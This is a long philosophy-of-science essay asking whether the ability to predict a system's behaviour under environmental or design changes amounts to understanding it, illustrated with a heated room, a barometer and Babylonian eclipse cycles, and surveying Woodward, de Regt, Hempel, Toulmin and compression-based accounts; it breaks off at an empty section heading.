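# Whether predicting how a system behaves under changed conditions counts as understanding it

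## What it means to predict a system under changed conditions

Scientists try both to predict what systems will do and to understand how they work. Philosophers of science have long debated how these two aims are related, and economists, statisticians and students of complex systems (systems of many interacting parts, such as an economy or the weather) have their own versions of the question. Some hold that the aims are nearly the same, because understanding a system means being able to say how it would behave if its design or surroundings were different. Others hold that a person can achieve either aim without the other. Still others doubt that anyone can predict complex systems at all.

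Much of the disagreement depends on which predictions people have in mind. Someone can forecast next week's tides from a century of tide tables, but the tables may not help them predict how the tides would change if engineers built a barrage across the estuary.

### A heated room

Take a room with an electric heater that runs at constant power and has no thermostat. Heat leaks out through the walls, the windows and the gaps around the door, and it leaks faster the bigger the difference between indoors and outdoors. The room therefore warms up until it loses heat as fast as the heater supplies it, and there the temperature settles. If the heater supplies P watts, and the room loses k watts for every degree of difference, the balance is

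P = k × (T − T_out), which gives T = T_out + P/k.

With a 2,000-watt heater and a loss of 100 watts per degree, the room settles at 20 degrees above the outdoor temperature.

The physicist David MacKay uses the same relation for whole houses. In *Smarter heating*, he calculates the power a house needs by multiplying the average temperature difference by the building's "leakiness" and dividing by the efficiency of the heating system. His companion chapter, *Heating II*, calculates leakiness by adding a contribution from each wall, roof, floor, door and window, based on its area and how easily heat passes through it, and another for escaping air. MacKay treats leakiness as a property of the building and the total temperature difference over a season as a property of the weather.

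The same division applies to systems in general. An *environmental change* alters a system's inputs or surroundings but not its construction, as when the weather changes or someone turns up the heater. A *design change* alters the system's parts or how they are connected, as when someone adds insulation.

Suppose a record-keeper has logged a room's indoor and outdoor temperatures for years without ever touching the heater or looking inside the walls. He has learned only that it is 20 degrees warmer indoors than outdoors. His rule works on days like those in his log, and also in a cold spell worse than any he has recorded. When it is −10 outside, he correctly predicts 10 inside. Then the owner insulates the room, which halves k to 50 watts per degree. The gap becomes 40 degrees, and the record-keeper's predictions are now 20 degrees too low.

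| What happens | Kind of change | True gap | Record-keeper's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day like those in the log | none | 20 degrees | 20 degrees |
| Outdoors falls to −10 | environmental | 20 degrees | 20 degrees |
| The owner turns the heater up to 3,000 W | environmental | 30 degrees | 20 degrees |
| Insulation halves k | design | 40 degrees | 20 degrees |

The heater row shows that a change to the environment can make a prediction fail. The record-keeper's "20" is P divided by k, and neither quantity varied while he was keeping records. His rule holds under any change to the surroundings or the walls that leaves this ratio the same, and it fails under most others. Statisticians study such changes as distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model is fitted and those in which it is used, and they distinguish several types.

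The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright, in *A Case Study in Realism*, retells a 1944 example from Trygve Haavelmo, one of the founders of econometrics. Speed tests on a flat, dry road could yield a very accurate relation between the position of a car's accelerator pedal and its top speed. A driver could get by on that relation, but it doesn't explain how the car works, and it may fail as soon as any working part changes. Cartwright adds that pressing the pedal really does cause the car to go faster. Even a genuine causal relation, then, can depend on how a system's parts are arranged and hold only as long as that arrangement lasts.

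The full formula solves this problem only partly. Someone who knows that T = T_out + P/k, and is told that k has halved, can work out the new gap. But builders usually say that they have made the walls twice as thick, not what the new value of k is. Working out k from the thickness requires another relation. Do the Math's *This Thermal House* explains that the heat flowing through a slab of material equals its conductivity times its area times the temperature difference, divided by its thickness. Doubling the thickness of the walls therefore halves the heat lost through them per degree of temperature difference. If the walls accounted for 60 of the original 100 watts per degree, and windows and draughts for the other 40, k drops to 70 and the gap grows to about 29 degrees, rather than the 40 it would reach if k had halved. The formula combines these details of the building into the single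 number k, so someone who knows only the formula cannot work out the effect of changing one of them.

### Seeing a value and setting it

Records can also mislead when one event reliably predicts another without causing it. The standard illustration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* credits to Richard Jeffrey (1969), is a barometer. When the atmospheric pressure in a region drops far enough, the mercury in the barometer falls, and a storm arrives shortly afterwards. Anyone who watches the barometer can predict storms from it, but nobody can bring on a storm by forcing the reading down.

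James Woodward (2007), in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, uses a barometer to distinguish observing a variable from intervening on it. The sentence "if the reading were low, there would be a storm" is true when understood as a claim about observation, because someone who sees a low reading can infer low air pressure, and from that a storm. But if someone sets the reading low, it no longer depends on the pressure and so is no evidence of it, which makes the sentence false. Woodward suggests that an experimenter could test this by setting the reading according to a randomising device that is independent of the pressure. The correlation between readings and storms would then disappear.

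An *intervention*, as the term is used here, sets one variable from outside while leaving the rest of the system's workings alone. Woodward's full definition adds conditions that exclude subtler problem cases. A natural accident can be an intervention, and many deliberate human acts are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who moves a barometer dial freely but looks at the atmospheric pressure first and chooses the setting to match. Because the setting still depends on the pressure, storms still follow low readings, even though the dial has no effect on the weather.

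A barometer reading correlates with storms without causing them, but a heater can warm a room without its power correlating with the room's temperature. Suppose a caretaker adjusts the heater every morning to keep the room at 20 degrees. With k at 100, he needs 1,500 watts when it is 5 degrees outside and 3,000 watts when it is −10. A log of this room would show the power changing all winter while the indoor temperature stayed the same, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the heater has no effect on the temperature. Someone who *sees* 3,000 watts in the log should infer that it was −10 outside and 20 inside, but someone who *sets* the heater to 3,000 watts on a 5-degree day will heat the room to 35.

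The terms "environmental change" and "design change" describe what changed, while "intervention" describes how the change came about, and in particular whether anything else changed with it. A cold spell often brings wind. If the outdoor temperature falls from 5 to −10 degrees and a gale drives enough extra air through the gaps in the building to raise k from 100 to 125, the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures shrinks to 16 degrees and the room cools from 25 to 6. The cold alone accounts for 15 of those 19 degrees. Although the builders have changed nothing, this is not a clean intervention on the outdoor temperature, and anyone who treats it as one will overestimate how much the cold cools the room.

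### How much a prediction claims

The record-keeper predicted an exact temperature for the insulated room and was wrong. Someone who knows only that insulation slows the loss of heat can correctly predict that the room will be warmer, even if she does not know the heater's power P or the value of k and could not predict the temperature to within 10 degrees. Her prediction holds for every positive P and k, because reducing k always increases P/k, provided the heater keeps running at the same power. In the caretaker's room, insulation leaves the temperature at 20 and cuts the electricity bill instead.

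She makes a *qualitative prediction*, which gives a direction, an order or a kind of outcome, but no magnitude. "Warmer" is a direction, and "insulating the walls will do more than sealing the door" is an order. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* gives an example of a kind of outcome. A spectator at a chess game between Garry Kasparov and a much weaker player may be unable to predict the moves, but can still predict that the game will end in one of the many positions that count as wins for Kasparov. This prediction doesn't specify the final position, but it can still turn out false.

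A *point prediction* is a prediction of a specific value, state or event, such as "the room will be 40 degrees warmer than outdoors" or "a storm will reach the harbour on Tuesday afternoon".

A *coarse prediction* concerns averages or other aggregates. It gives up detail, so people tend to confuse it with a qualitative prediction, but it may still be numerical. MacKay's method for heating bills is an example. If the outdoor temperature averages 5 degrees in January, the caretaker's room needs 100 × 15 × 744 watt-hours over the month's 744 hours, or about 1,116 kilowatt-hours. The calculation doesn't require knowing which days will be cold, so long as none is so warm that the heater goes off.

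### What is in dispute

Philosophers do not agree on a definition of understanding, but much recent work describes it in similar terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), many writers think that a person who understands something grasps relations of dependence, of which causation is only one kind. Robert Nozick wrote in 1981 that understanding places a thing in "a network of possibility" by showing how it would connect with things that are not actually there. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* reports a similar suggestion from Stephen Grimm, that the thing understood is like a system whose parts depend on one another. If that is roughly right, a natural test of understanding is to ask *what-if questions* about how a system would behave if it or its surroundings were different. The feeling of having understood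 is a much poorer test, since bad explanations can produce it too.

It is less clear whether success on such questions is *sufficient* for understanding. Suppose an engineer gives the record-keeper a table of the correct gap for every heater on the market and every thickness of wall. The record-keeper can now answer all the questions the table covers, but he still may not see why doubling the heater's power has the same effect as halving k, which is obvious to anyone with the formula. A defender of sufficiency can reply that this lack of understanding will show up as soon as someone asks about a change that is not in the table. The disagreement is over whether every failure of understanding must eventually lead to a wrong or missing prediction.

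Some economists have set out to build models that are, in effect, such tables. Cartwright describes the school of the econometrician David Hendry as wanting only equations for predicting what would happen to one quantity if somebody manipulated another. Their predecessors at the Cowles Commission, a research group in post-war Chicago, thought that control required knowledge of the underlying structure, but Hendry's school hoped to achieve control without that knowledge. If they could succeed, predicting the effects of changes would be separate from understanding the system in practice as well as in principle.

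In *Artificial Intelligence, Chaos, Prediction and Understanding in Science*, the physicist Miguel Sanjuán (2020) argues that prediction and understanding are very different. He cites a machine-learning program that forecast a chaotic system, a standard model in the study of turbulence, about eight times further ahead than earlier methods, using past data and no knowledge of the equations. The result is impressive, but the system itself stayed the same throughout. The example is therefore evidence against the idea that forecasting under familiar conditions amounts to understanding. It would be harder to deny that a program understood the system if it could also predict what would happen after one of the equations was changed, but Sanjuán's example does not show a program doing this.

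Understanding a system does not seem to require predicting exact values, since the woman who could only say "warmer" surely understands something about the room. Even requiring a prediction of the direction of change can be too strict. Woodward discusses a case in which contraceptive pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which itself causes thrombosis. A doctor who knows both routes but not their strengths cannot say whether the pills will raise or lower the risk overall. She can still say that they would raise it in women who could not become pregnant anyway. She can therefore predict some of the pills' effects, but it is unclear how many she must be able to predict to count as understanding them.

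Prediction may not even be possible for some complex systems. In a chaotic system, two almost identical states grow apart exponentially, so a tiny error in measuring the present state ruins a forecast of the distant future. Sanjuán takes this to rule out long-term prediction. The argument is about point predictions of the system's state, and does not by itself settle whether we can predict averages or the direction in which the system would move if something pushed it.

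If understanding a system requires point predictions far into the future, and chaos rules those out for the weather, then nobody understands the weather. That is hard to reconcile with how much meteorologists can explain about why a storm formed. Someone who rejects this conclusion has to either deny that understanding requires prediction or accept a less demanding kind of prediction.

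## The view that understanding is the ability to predict the effects of changes

Philosophers who tie understanding to prediction mostly mean the ability to answer what-if questions. For them, someone understands a heated room if she can say what would happen to its temperature with a stronger heater or thicker walls. Being able to forecast next Tuesday's temperature matters much less, since that depends on the weather. The standard statement of the view is James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003), although the theory it presents is one of explanation. Other philosophers have worked out what a person must be able to do with an explanation to understand.

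### Explanations that answer what-if questions

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, begins with a textbook problem about a long, straight wire with electric charge spread evenly along it. To explain the strength of the electric field around the wire, a physicist divides the wire into tiny segments, treats each one as a point charge, works out its contribution from Coulomb's law and adds up the contributions. The result is

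E = λ / (2πε₀r),

where λ is the charge per unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant.

An older school of philosophers held that this derivation explains the field because the field follows logically from a law of nature plus some facts about the wire. Woodward agrees that it follows, but he thinks the derivation explains the field because the physicist can use the same reasoning to work out how the field would change if she doubled the charge or moved further away. She can also redo the calculation for a wire bent into a circle or a coil, or for a charged sphere.

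The finished formula covers only changes in charge and distance. Bending the wire is a design change, so the physicist has to go back to Coulomb's law and the segments. Similarly, to predict how thicker walls would affect the heated room, one has to go back from k to the separate walls, windows and draughts.

Woodward holds that answering a range of what-if questions is both necessary and sufficient for explaining something. The necessity condition rules out explanations that cite irrelevant facts. In a well-known example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, a man takes contraceptive pills and does not become pregnant. No man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, but the pills don't explain why this man didn't, because he would not have become pregnant without them either. Similarly, the physicist can leave out whether the wire is copper or iron.

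The claim that predicting the effects of changes is sufficient for understanding is bolder than the claim that it is necessary. If Woodward is right, an explanation needs no law of nature and no sudden insight, as long as it correctly implies what would have happened under different conditions. Most counterexamples to the view, including lookup tables, challenge the sufficiency claim.

### What counts as changing one thing

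Woodward restricts the what-if questions to changes caused by interventions because of cases like the barometer and the storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four conditions that he and Christopher Hitchcock place on interventions. Suppose a tester wants to know whether the heater's power affects the room's temperature. It is 5 degrees outside, k is 100, and she turns the power up from 1,500 to 3,000 watts.

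1. Her action must be the only thing that now determines the power. If the caretaker keeps readjusting the dial after her, the power still depends partly on the weather.
2. Her action must not affect the temperature by a route that bypasses the heater. If she leaves the door ajar and so raises k to 125, the room settles at 29 degrees instead of 35. She will conclude that the extra power adds 9 degrees, when with the door shut it would have added 15.
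3. Nothing that causes her action may affect the temperature by another route. If she turns the heater up only when the sun comes out, the sun will be warming the room too.
4. Other causes of the temperature must stay as they were. Nobody may open a window at the same moment, even by coincidence.

Woodward argues that two things can be correlated by coincidence, even though neither causes the other and they share no common cause.

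A power cut that has nothing to do with the weather could satisfy all four conditions. People also need not be able to make the change. The moon's gravity explains the tides although nobody can move the moon, and Woodward (2000) says that what matters is whether the relation correctly describes what would happen if somebody moved it.

The conditions also define the size of an effect precisely. It is the difference between the values a quantity would take under two settings, in the same background circumstances. Raising the heater from 2,000 to 3,000 watts warms the room by 10 degrees when k is 100 and by 20 degrees when k is 50, so the effect of another kilowatt can't be stated without specifying the building.

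Two models can fit the same records equally well and still disagree about interventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an algebraic example that carries over to the room. Let X be the heater's power, Y the temperature of its metal casing and Z the temperature of the room, and suppose that

Y = aX + U and Z = bX + cY + V,

where a, b and c are constants and U and V stand for everything the model leaves out. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = dX + W, where d = b + ac and W = cU + V. If an engineer keeps the equation for Y and replaces the equation for Z with this new one, her model implies exactly the same correlations as before. But the casing no longer appears among the causes of the room's temperature. Now suppose she runs cold water through a pipe around the casing and leaves the power alone. According to the original model the room will cool, provided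 c is positive, and according to the rearranged one it will not. On Woodward's view, the model that gets this right is the one that describes the causes correctly.

Critics have long complained that such theories are circular, because they explain causation in terms of interventions and interventions in terms of causes. Woodward concedes that he has not reduced causation to anything simpler, but he denies that the circle is vicious. The tester has to know about the dial, the door, the sun and the window, but she does not have to know beforehand whether the heater warms the room. If she did, nobody could learn about causes from experiments.

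His account also has consequences that other philosophers reject, so it is hardly empty. If the caretaker forgets to switch on the heater, Woodward counts the caretaker's failure as a cause of the cold, since the room would have been warm if he had remembered. Philosophers who think a cause must pass energy or some other conserved quantity to its effect cannot agree, because a heater that is off passes nothing to the room.

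### Relations that survive the change

A relation can be used to answer what-if questions only if it is *invariant*, meaning that it continues to hold across some range of changes. For a relation to be explanatory, Woodward requires that it continue to hold under interventions on the conditions it mentions, which is more demanding than holding under other changes. For example, "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" remains true however the weather changes, but becomes false when somebody drops a penny into the pocket, because the penny does not turn into a dime.

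The record-keeper's rule does better than the rule about the coins because it would still hold if someone enclosed the house in a climate chamber and chilled the air around it. So the record-keeper can explain why the room is colder in January than in May, but not why it is 20 degrees warmer than the air outside, because his rule includes neither the heater nor the walls.

The formula T = T_out + P/k also holds under interventions on the power and on k, and MacKay's method of adding up the leakiness of each wall and window covers changes to the walls and windows. All of these relations would fail under some changes, such as the heater setting fire to the curtains, so invariance is a matter of degree. In *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"*, Ned Hall is persuaded by Woodward's argument that the explanatory value of a set of equations depends on how invariant they are.

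This view helps make sense of fields that have few laws of nature. Woodward discusses an equation that relates the height of plants to the water and fertiliser they receive. Nobody would call it a law, and it may fail for other species or in other soils. It explains the plants' height if it would still hold when a gardener gave them more water, but not if it merely summarises the plants that someone happened to measure. Econometricians make the same distinction when they call some equations "structural".

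Woodward also distinguishes invariance from breadth. A generalisation may describe many different systems and still fail when someone intervenes on any of them.

### From having an explanation to being able to use it

Someone who copied T = T_out + P/k into a notebook without being able to use it would have an explanation but would not understand the room. Several philosophers therefore say that understanding is an ability, though they disagree about which one.

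Henk de Regt, who developed his account partly with Dennis Dieks, calls a theory *intelligible* to a group of scientists if it has qualities that help them use it. His test, as quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his 2017 book, is whether the scientists can recognise the theory's "qualitatively characteristic consequences" without doing exact calculations. His best-known example is the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules. Anyone who grasps it can see that heating a sealed container makes the molecules move faster and strike the walls harder, so the pressure rises. The woman who could say only that insulation would make the room warmer passes the same sort of test, provided she worked it out from some idea of how heat escapes.

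Whether a theory passes De Regt's test depends on the scientists using it. Lord Kelvin thought that physicists understood a subject when they could make a mechanical model of it, and such models made theories easier to use for physicists with his training. Quantum theory is poorly suited to mechanical models, so physicists had to learn other ways to see its consequences. De Regt also offers his test only as a sufficient condition, so a theory that fails it might still be intelligible.

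De Regt says that scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that draws on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is consistent. He does not require the theory to be true. De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, argues that scientists often gain understanding from models that are highly unrealistic or even fictional. If understanding required truth, scientists would understand much less than they think. He concludes that it does not, and identifies understanding with the skill of using a theory to predict how a system will behave.

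An old theory of heat shows both the appeal of this position and the difficulty with it. Many eighteenth-century physicists thought that heat was a weightless fluid called caloric, which flowed from hot bodies to cold ones. They could answer every question about the heated room correctly, because on their theory thicker walls slow the fluid down and a stronger heater supplies more of it. But the theory could not explain friction. In 1798 Count Rumford reported that boring a cannon produced heat for as long as the boring continued, although the metal should have contained only a limited amount of caloric. A defender of de Regt can say that believers in caloric understood heated rooms but not friction, while someone who thinks understanding requires a true theory will say that they had only a useful way of calculating.

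The reviewer also objects that made-to-measure stories can be intelligible, consistent and faithful to the evidence, yet it is hard to see why they should give anyone understanding. Another problem is the old flagpole puzzle. Given the angle of the sun, a surveyor can calculate the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, or the height from the shadow, but the shadow does not seem to explain the height. De Regt accepts that in some contexts it does. Woodward could give a better answer, that lengthening the shadow, for instance by waiting until evening, does not change the height of the pole. Skill at prediction looks much more like understanding when the predictions concern interventions.

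Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski (2015) combine the two approaches. They hold that understanding something is the ability to draw correct what-if inferences about it, and that other people can judge whether someone has this ability only from her performance. They also count reasoning with external aids, so a scientist who works out the answers by running a computer model is still reasoning, with part of the work taking place outside her head.

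Kuorikoski and Ylikoski differ from de Regt on this point. A heating engineer might have software that gives the right temperature for any house, but be unable to tell, before running it, whether an alteration will make the house warmer or cooler. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski could say that the engineer and her software together understand heating rather well, but by de Regt's test, the theory inside the software is not intelligible to her.

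Alison Hills thinks understanding takes more than prediction. In *Understanding Why* she says that someone who understands why something is so can follow another person's explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can also infer the result from the reason and the reason from the result, and can do both in similar but different cases. For the room, inferring results from reasons means predicting the gap from the power and the insulation, and inferring reasons from results means diagnosing a fault. If the room is only 10 degrees warmer than outdoors instead of 20, someone who understands it will suspect that the heater is running at half power or that k has doubled, and will look for an open window. Anyone who can predict the effect of each possible fault can in principle work backwards to the cause, but only if she thinks of the right faults.

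Finnur Dellsén, who is less concerned with performance, argues in *Beyond explanation* (2020) that a person understands a phenomenon if she grasps a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of its place in a network of dependence relations. The network includes both what the phenomenon depends on and what depends on it, so she can understand a phenomenon without being able to explain it. Newton, for example, declined to say what caused gravity, but he knew that the tides, the orbits of the planets and the fall of an apple depended on it.

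These accounts also measure degrees of understanding differently.

| Account | What makes for more understanding |
|---|---|
| Woodward | Explanations whose relations survive a wider range of interventions |
| De Regt | Greater skill in seeing what a theory implies, though his formal test is pass or fail |
| Kuorikoski and Ylikoski | Correct answers to more what-if questions |
| Hills | Having the abilities more fully, and in cases less like the original |
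| Dellsén | A more accurate and more comprehensive model of the dependencies |

None of these accounts gives a single scale for measuring understanding. One person may know roughly how everything in a house affects its temperature, while another can calculate the effect of the windows to a tenth of a degree but knows nothing about the rest. Dellsén's criterion of comprehensiveness favors the first person and his criterion of accuracy favors the second, so without a way to weigh the two criteria, nobody can say who understands the house better. Counting correct answers doesn't solve the problem, because one question about the windows can be turned into a hundred by varying the thickness of the glass.

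### Testing performance instead of the feeling

One argument for these accounts is that the feeling of understanding is unreliable. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published twelve studies of what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. In the first, 16 graduate students at Yale rated how well they understood 48 things, many of them everyday devices, on a seven-point scale. The researchers then asked them to write step-by-step explanations of how a few of the devices worked, such as a zip, a flush toilet, a cylinder lock and a helicopter, and to rate their understanding again.

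Next, the students got a question that was hard to answer without knowing the device's *mechanism*, meaning its parts and the causal relations between them that produce its behaviour. For the helicopter, they had to explain how it goes from hovering to flying forwards. They rated themselves again, then read an expert's description.

Their ratings dropped after they tried to explain the devices. The researchers found the same pattern in 33 Yale undergraduates, and again in 24 students at a less selective university. People were less overconfident about facts, such as the capitals of countries, than about devices. Their ratings dropped little or not at all for procedures, such as baking biscuits, or for the plots of films. A general tendency to boast would not explain these differences, since it should have inflated all the ratings alike.

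After trying to answer questions about how something works, people usually lower their estimate of how well they understand it. The studies mostly measure these self-ratings, so they do not prove that understanding *is* the ability to answer such questions. Ylikoski has argued that scientists can overestimate their understanding in the same way, and that they too should judge understanding by the what-if inferences a person can make.

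People can apply the same test to themselves without having read any philosophy of science. The LessWrong forum post *Interactive model knob-turning* recommends treating a mental model as a box with knobs that each control one aspect of the system. It credits the phrase "turning the knobs" to Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett. Someone learning how a rocket works should at least be able to calculate its speed at a given time after launch, but she should also ask what would happen if gravity were stronger, if the atmosphere had no oxygen, or if the fuel were Diet Coke and Mentos.

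Stronger gravity and an atmosphere without oxygen are environmental changes, while new fuel is a design change. The oxygen question is a particularly good one. A rocket carries its own oxidiser, so the engine would burn as before, but a learner who pictures a rocket as a kind of jet engine will get this wrong, even if she has every speed in the table right.

The post doesn't require people to be able to work out the effect of every change, only to know which calculation would give the answer. It also suggests talking through possible changes with someone else. For example, a programmer investigating a system failure might say that if the database went down, every request in that period should have failed, whereas an unstable network would have made only some fail. Her colleague may reply that she has misunderstood the system, or may know which of the two happened. Conversation on its own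 can establish only that they share a model, which may be wrong. They need the server's records to check whether it fits the system.

### Understanding as predictive compression

In a September draft titled *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) ask why people have a concept of understanding. They answer that people constantly have to decide whom to rely on and whom to learn from. A passenger wants a pilot who can cope with conditions she has not met before, but the pilot's record comes mostly from routine flights and is little evidence of that ability. It is quicker and safer to find out whether she understands flying by asking her to explain a principle or posing an unusual case. This would also explain why teachers set problems that their pupils have not seen, since a pupil who has memorised the answers may so far have the same marks as one who has grasped the principle.

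On their account, the passenger is looking for a mental model of how the parts of a domain depend on one another. A person with such a model can make predictions, and she does not need to store what she can predict. Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets to three laws. With these laws and a few observations of Venus, he could work out where the planet would be on later days.

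They make this precise with the mathematics of information. An outcome to which a model gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits to record, so a certainty costs nothing, an even chance costs one bit and a 1-in-64 chance costs six. Let L(M) be the number of bits needed to write down a model M, L(D) the number needed to write down some data D without it, and L(D|M) the number needed to write down the data with its help. The model compresses the data if

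L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D).

Under one definition, a system understands a domain if and only if it has a mental model that is sensitive to the domain's structure and helps the system predict and compress data about that domain. Understanding is deeper when the model is more compact, is more accurate on new data and applies to a wider range of data. Newton's laws give a deeper understanding than Kepler's because they also cover moons, comets and falling bodies.

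Compression alone is not enough for understanding. A stenographer could shorten Brahe's records by rewriting them in shorthand, but this would not help anyone predict the position of Venus. Queloz and Beckmann reply that the stenographer has also exploited a structure, but that of the notation rather than the heavens.

The record-keeper's log raises a harder problem, because the rule "add 20" compresses it slightly better than the formula T = T_out + P/k, although only the formula shows what insulation would do. Suppose the log covers 1,000 days, with one indoor and one outdoor reading a day, each a whole number within a range of 64 degrees. Written out in full, it takes 12,000 bits. With the rule, the record-keeper can leave out the indoor readings, so the log takes 6,000 bits plus the few needed to state the rule. The formula saves the same 6,000 bits but takes longer to state.

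The formula pulls ahead only when the data include other conditions. Given the heater power and k of a thousand different houses, it supplies the gap for every one of them, while the record-keeper would have to store a thousand separate gaps. Queloz and Beckmann allow for this by saying that the real aim is to minimise

L(D_future | M) + λL(M),

where D_future is data that have yet to come in and λ sets how much simplicity counts. Because nobody has those data, people have to fit their models to past data instead, and they may pick up correlations that will not last. Raising λ guards against needlessly complicated models, but here it would only favour the record-keeper's rule even more. Whether the formula shows deeper understanding depends on whether the future data include stronger heaters and thicker walls. The what-if questions thus come back in as a decision about which data to count.

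Queloz and Beckmann officially treat the ability to answer what-if questions as an *indicator* of understanding, along with giving principled explanations, solving hard cases and making errors that follow a pattern. They take understanding itself to be the mental model that underlies these performances. They criticise the philosopher Robert Brandom for equating understanding with practical mastery, because two people can have the same record of success and differ in how their minds are organised. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski can reply that if the difference matters, the two people will answer some what-if question differently.

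The definition also leads them to disagree with de Regt. They think that people prize short, teachable principles partly because understanding has to be demonstrated and taught to others. A model that nobody needs to explain can be arbitrarily complicated. They describe large climate models and many deep-learning systems as having "opaque" understanding, meaning that these systems predict well but are too complex to communicate. Such a model fails de Regt's test of intelligibility if no scientist can see what it implies before running it, however accurate its predictions are.

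## The view that prediction and understanding are separate achievements

Woodward and de Regt tie understanding to skill in prediction, but neither thinks that a good forecast is enough to explain an event. The philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim came much closer to that view in 1948, when they argued that explanations and predictions are the same kind of argument. In both, one deduces that an event occurs from one or more laws and some facts about the circumstances. For the heated room, the law is T = T_out + P/k, the facts are a 2,000-watt heater, a loss of 100 watts per degree and an outdoor temperature of 5 degrees, and the conclusion is that the room is at 25. Someone who writes this down the night before is predicting the temperature, and someone who writes it down the next day, after a visitor asks why the room is so warm, is explaining it.

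Philosophers came to call this the symmetry thesis. The thesis is that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction if it had been available in time, and that every adequate prediction could later serve as an explanation. Hempel came to doubt the second claim, and in 1965 he left it open and defended only the first. Koplik spots, for example, are small white spots inside a child's cheeks that reliably signal a measles rash within days, but hardly anyone would say that they explain the rash.

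Hempel was wary of the word "understanding", which he associated with a feeling. But *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2020) quotes him as allowing that an explanation lets us understand an event in one sense, by showing that it "was to be expected". His critics replied that people can expect an event without understanding it, and can understand an event that nobody could have expected.

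### Forecasts without a theory

Stephen Toulmin's *Foresight and Understanding* (1961) takes its main example from Babylonian astronomers, who forecast lunar eclipses by finding arithmetical patterns in centuries of records. As far as anyone can tell, they had no theory of what the moon was or why it went dark.

One of their patterns can be used to predict eclipses with little theory. The moon can pass into the earth's shadow only when it is full and close to one of the two points where its path crosses the sun's. Full moons come every 29.53 days on average, and the moon returns to the same crossing point every 27.21 days. Both 223 of the first interval and 242 of the second come to about 6,585 days, or 18 years and 11 days, so an eclipse is likely to be followed by another after that time. An astronomer can discover this by counting the days between eclipses, without knowing about the earth's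 shadow or the crossing points.

Toulmin contrasts the Babylonians with the Greek philosophers of Ionia, who speculated about what the heavenly bodies were made of and how they moved, but could forecast almost nothing. He thinks the Ionians were at least trying to understand the sky, whereas the Babylonians had become expert forecasters without understanding it. He adds that the Babylonians looked for similar cycles in earthquakes and plagues of locusts. They could not tell in advance that the method would work for eclipses and fail for locusts.

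This is a good argument against the idea that forecasting amounts to understanding, but a weaker one against Woodward, because a Babylonian astronomer, like the program in Sanjuán's example, could forecast only an undisturbed system. If the moon were 10 per cent further away, it would take about 15 per cent longer to go round the earth, and the 18-year cycle would be useless. Anyone with Newton's laws can work that out, but a Babylonian astronomer would have needed another few centuries of eclipses to find a new cycle.

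*Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an opinion article in The Transmitter, uses a later episode to make a similar point. For over a thousand years, astronomers predicted the positions of the planets with Ptolemy's system, which combined circles moving on circles. According to the article, accuracy barely improved when Newton's theory replaced it, and the real gain was that one law covered much more. The article leaves out Kepler, whose ellipses had already made planetary tables much more accurate than Ptolemy's. But Newton's gain over Kepler was mostly this wider coverage.

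### An oracle with every answer

A source that also answers the what-if questions is a harder case for Woodward. The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks imagined an oracle that predicts every observation perfectly but gives no hint of how. Chirimuuta reports that they denied it would count as a scientific theory, because scientists want to grasp how predictions arise and to develop a feeling for what a theory implies in particular situations.

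The simplest oracle is a very large table. If ten quantities determine a room's temperature (the heater's power, the weather, the thickness of each wall and so on) and each can take 100 values, a complete table has 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, entries. Printing it at a billion entries a second would take more than 3,000 years, and it would still not cover changes such as a second heater or a hole in the roof.

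A defender of the what-if view can appeal to these numbers. Nobody could have such a table, so anyone who answers that many questions must be working the answers out, which requires something like the formula. Freeborn (2026) reasons similarly in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. Like Queloz and Beckmann, he ties understanding to compression, so on his view a system that only memorises its data does not understand it, however good its answers.

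But the table's size only means that no one will ever have one. If understanding is just the ability to answer what-if questions, anyone who did have such a table would understand the room, which many people find absurd. A more realistic oracle, such as the heating engineer's software, avoids the size problem because it compresses the facts about the room, but its owner still learns temperatures one at a time.

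Michael Strevens says that the owner lacks a grasp of a correct explanation, which understanding requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that a person first grasps how one statement follows from others. In a good explanation, the steps of the deduction mirror the chain of causes, so a person who sees why the conclusion must follow also sees how the causes produce their effect. Someone who follows the derivation of T = T_out + P/k sees why the room must settle at that temperature, while the oracle's owner has only the conclusion.

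Kareem Khalifa adds a requirement about evidence. On his account, a person's understanding improves as it comes closer to the knowledge scientists have after comparing an explanation with its plausible rivals. If the room is cold, the oracle's owner cannot say why a draught is a better explanation than a weak heater. She can ask what the temperature would be in each case, but she has to think of both possibilities and interpret the answers herself.

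The physicist David Deutsch made a practical version of this complaint in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997). An oracle that predicted the result of any experiment could tell engineers that their spaceship would explode on take-off, but not how to prevent it. The engineers could submit altered designs one by one, but with 10²⁰ designs to choose from, they would need some idea of which alterations were worth trying. Someone with only the table of rooms would also miss misprints. If an entry implied that thicker walls make a room colder, they would believe it, while a person who understands heat would suspect an error.

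Defenders of the what-if view can answer that these are failures to predict. The engineers cannot say which kinds of change would prevent the explosion, and the owner of the table cannot say which answers would be surprising. De Regt's test, whether a person can see roughly what follows without doing the calculation, already covers these failures. The oracle objection then applies only to people who would count any source of correct answers as understanding. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski are the most exposed to it, unless they can find a reason to exclude outside aids whose workings a person cannot see.

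### Opening the box

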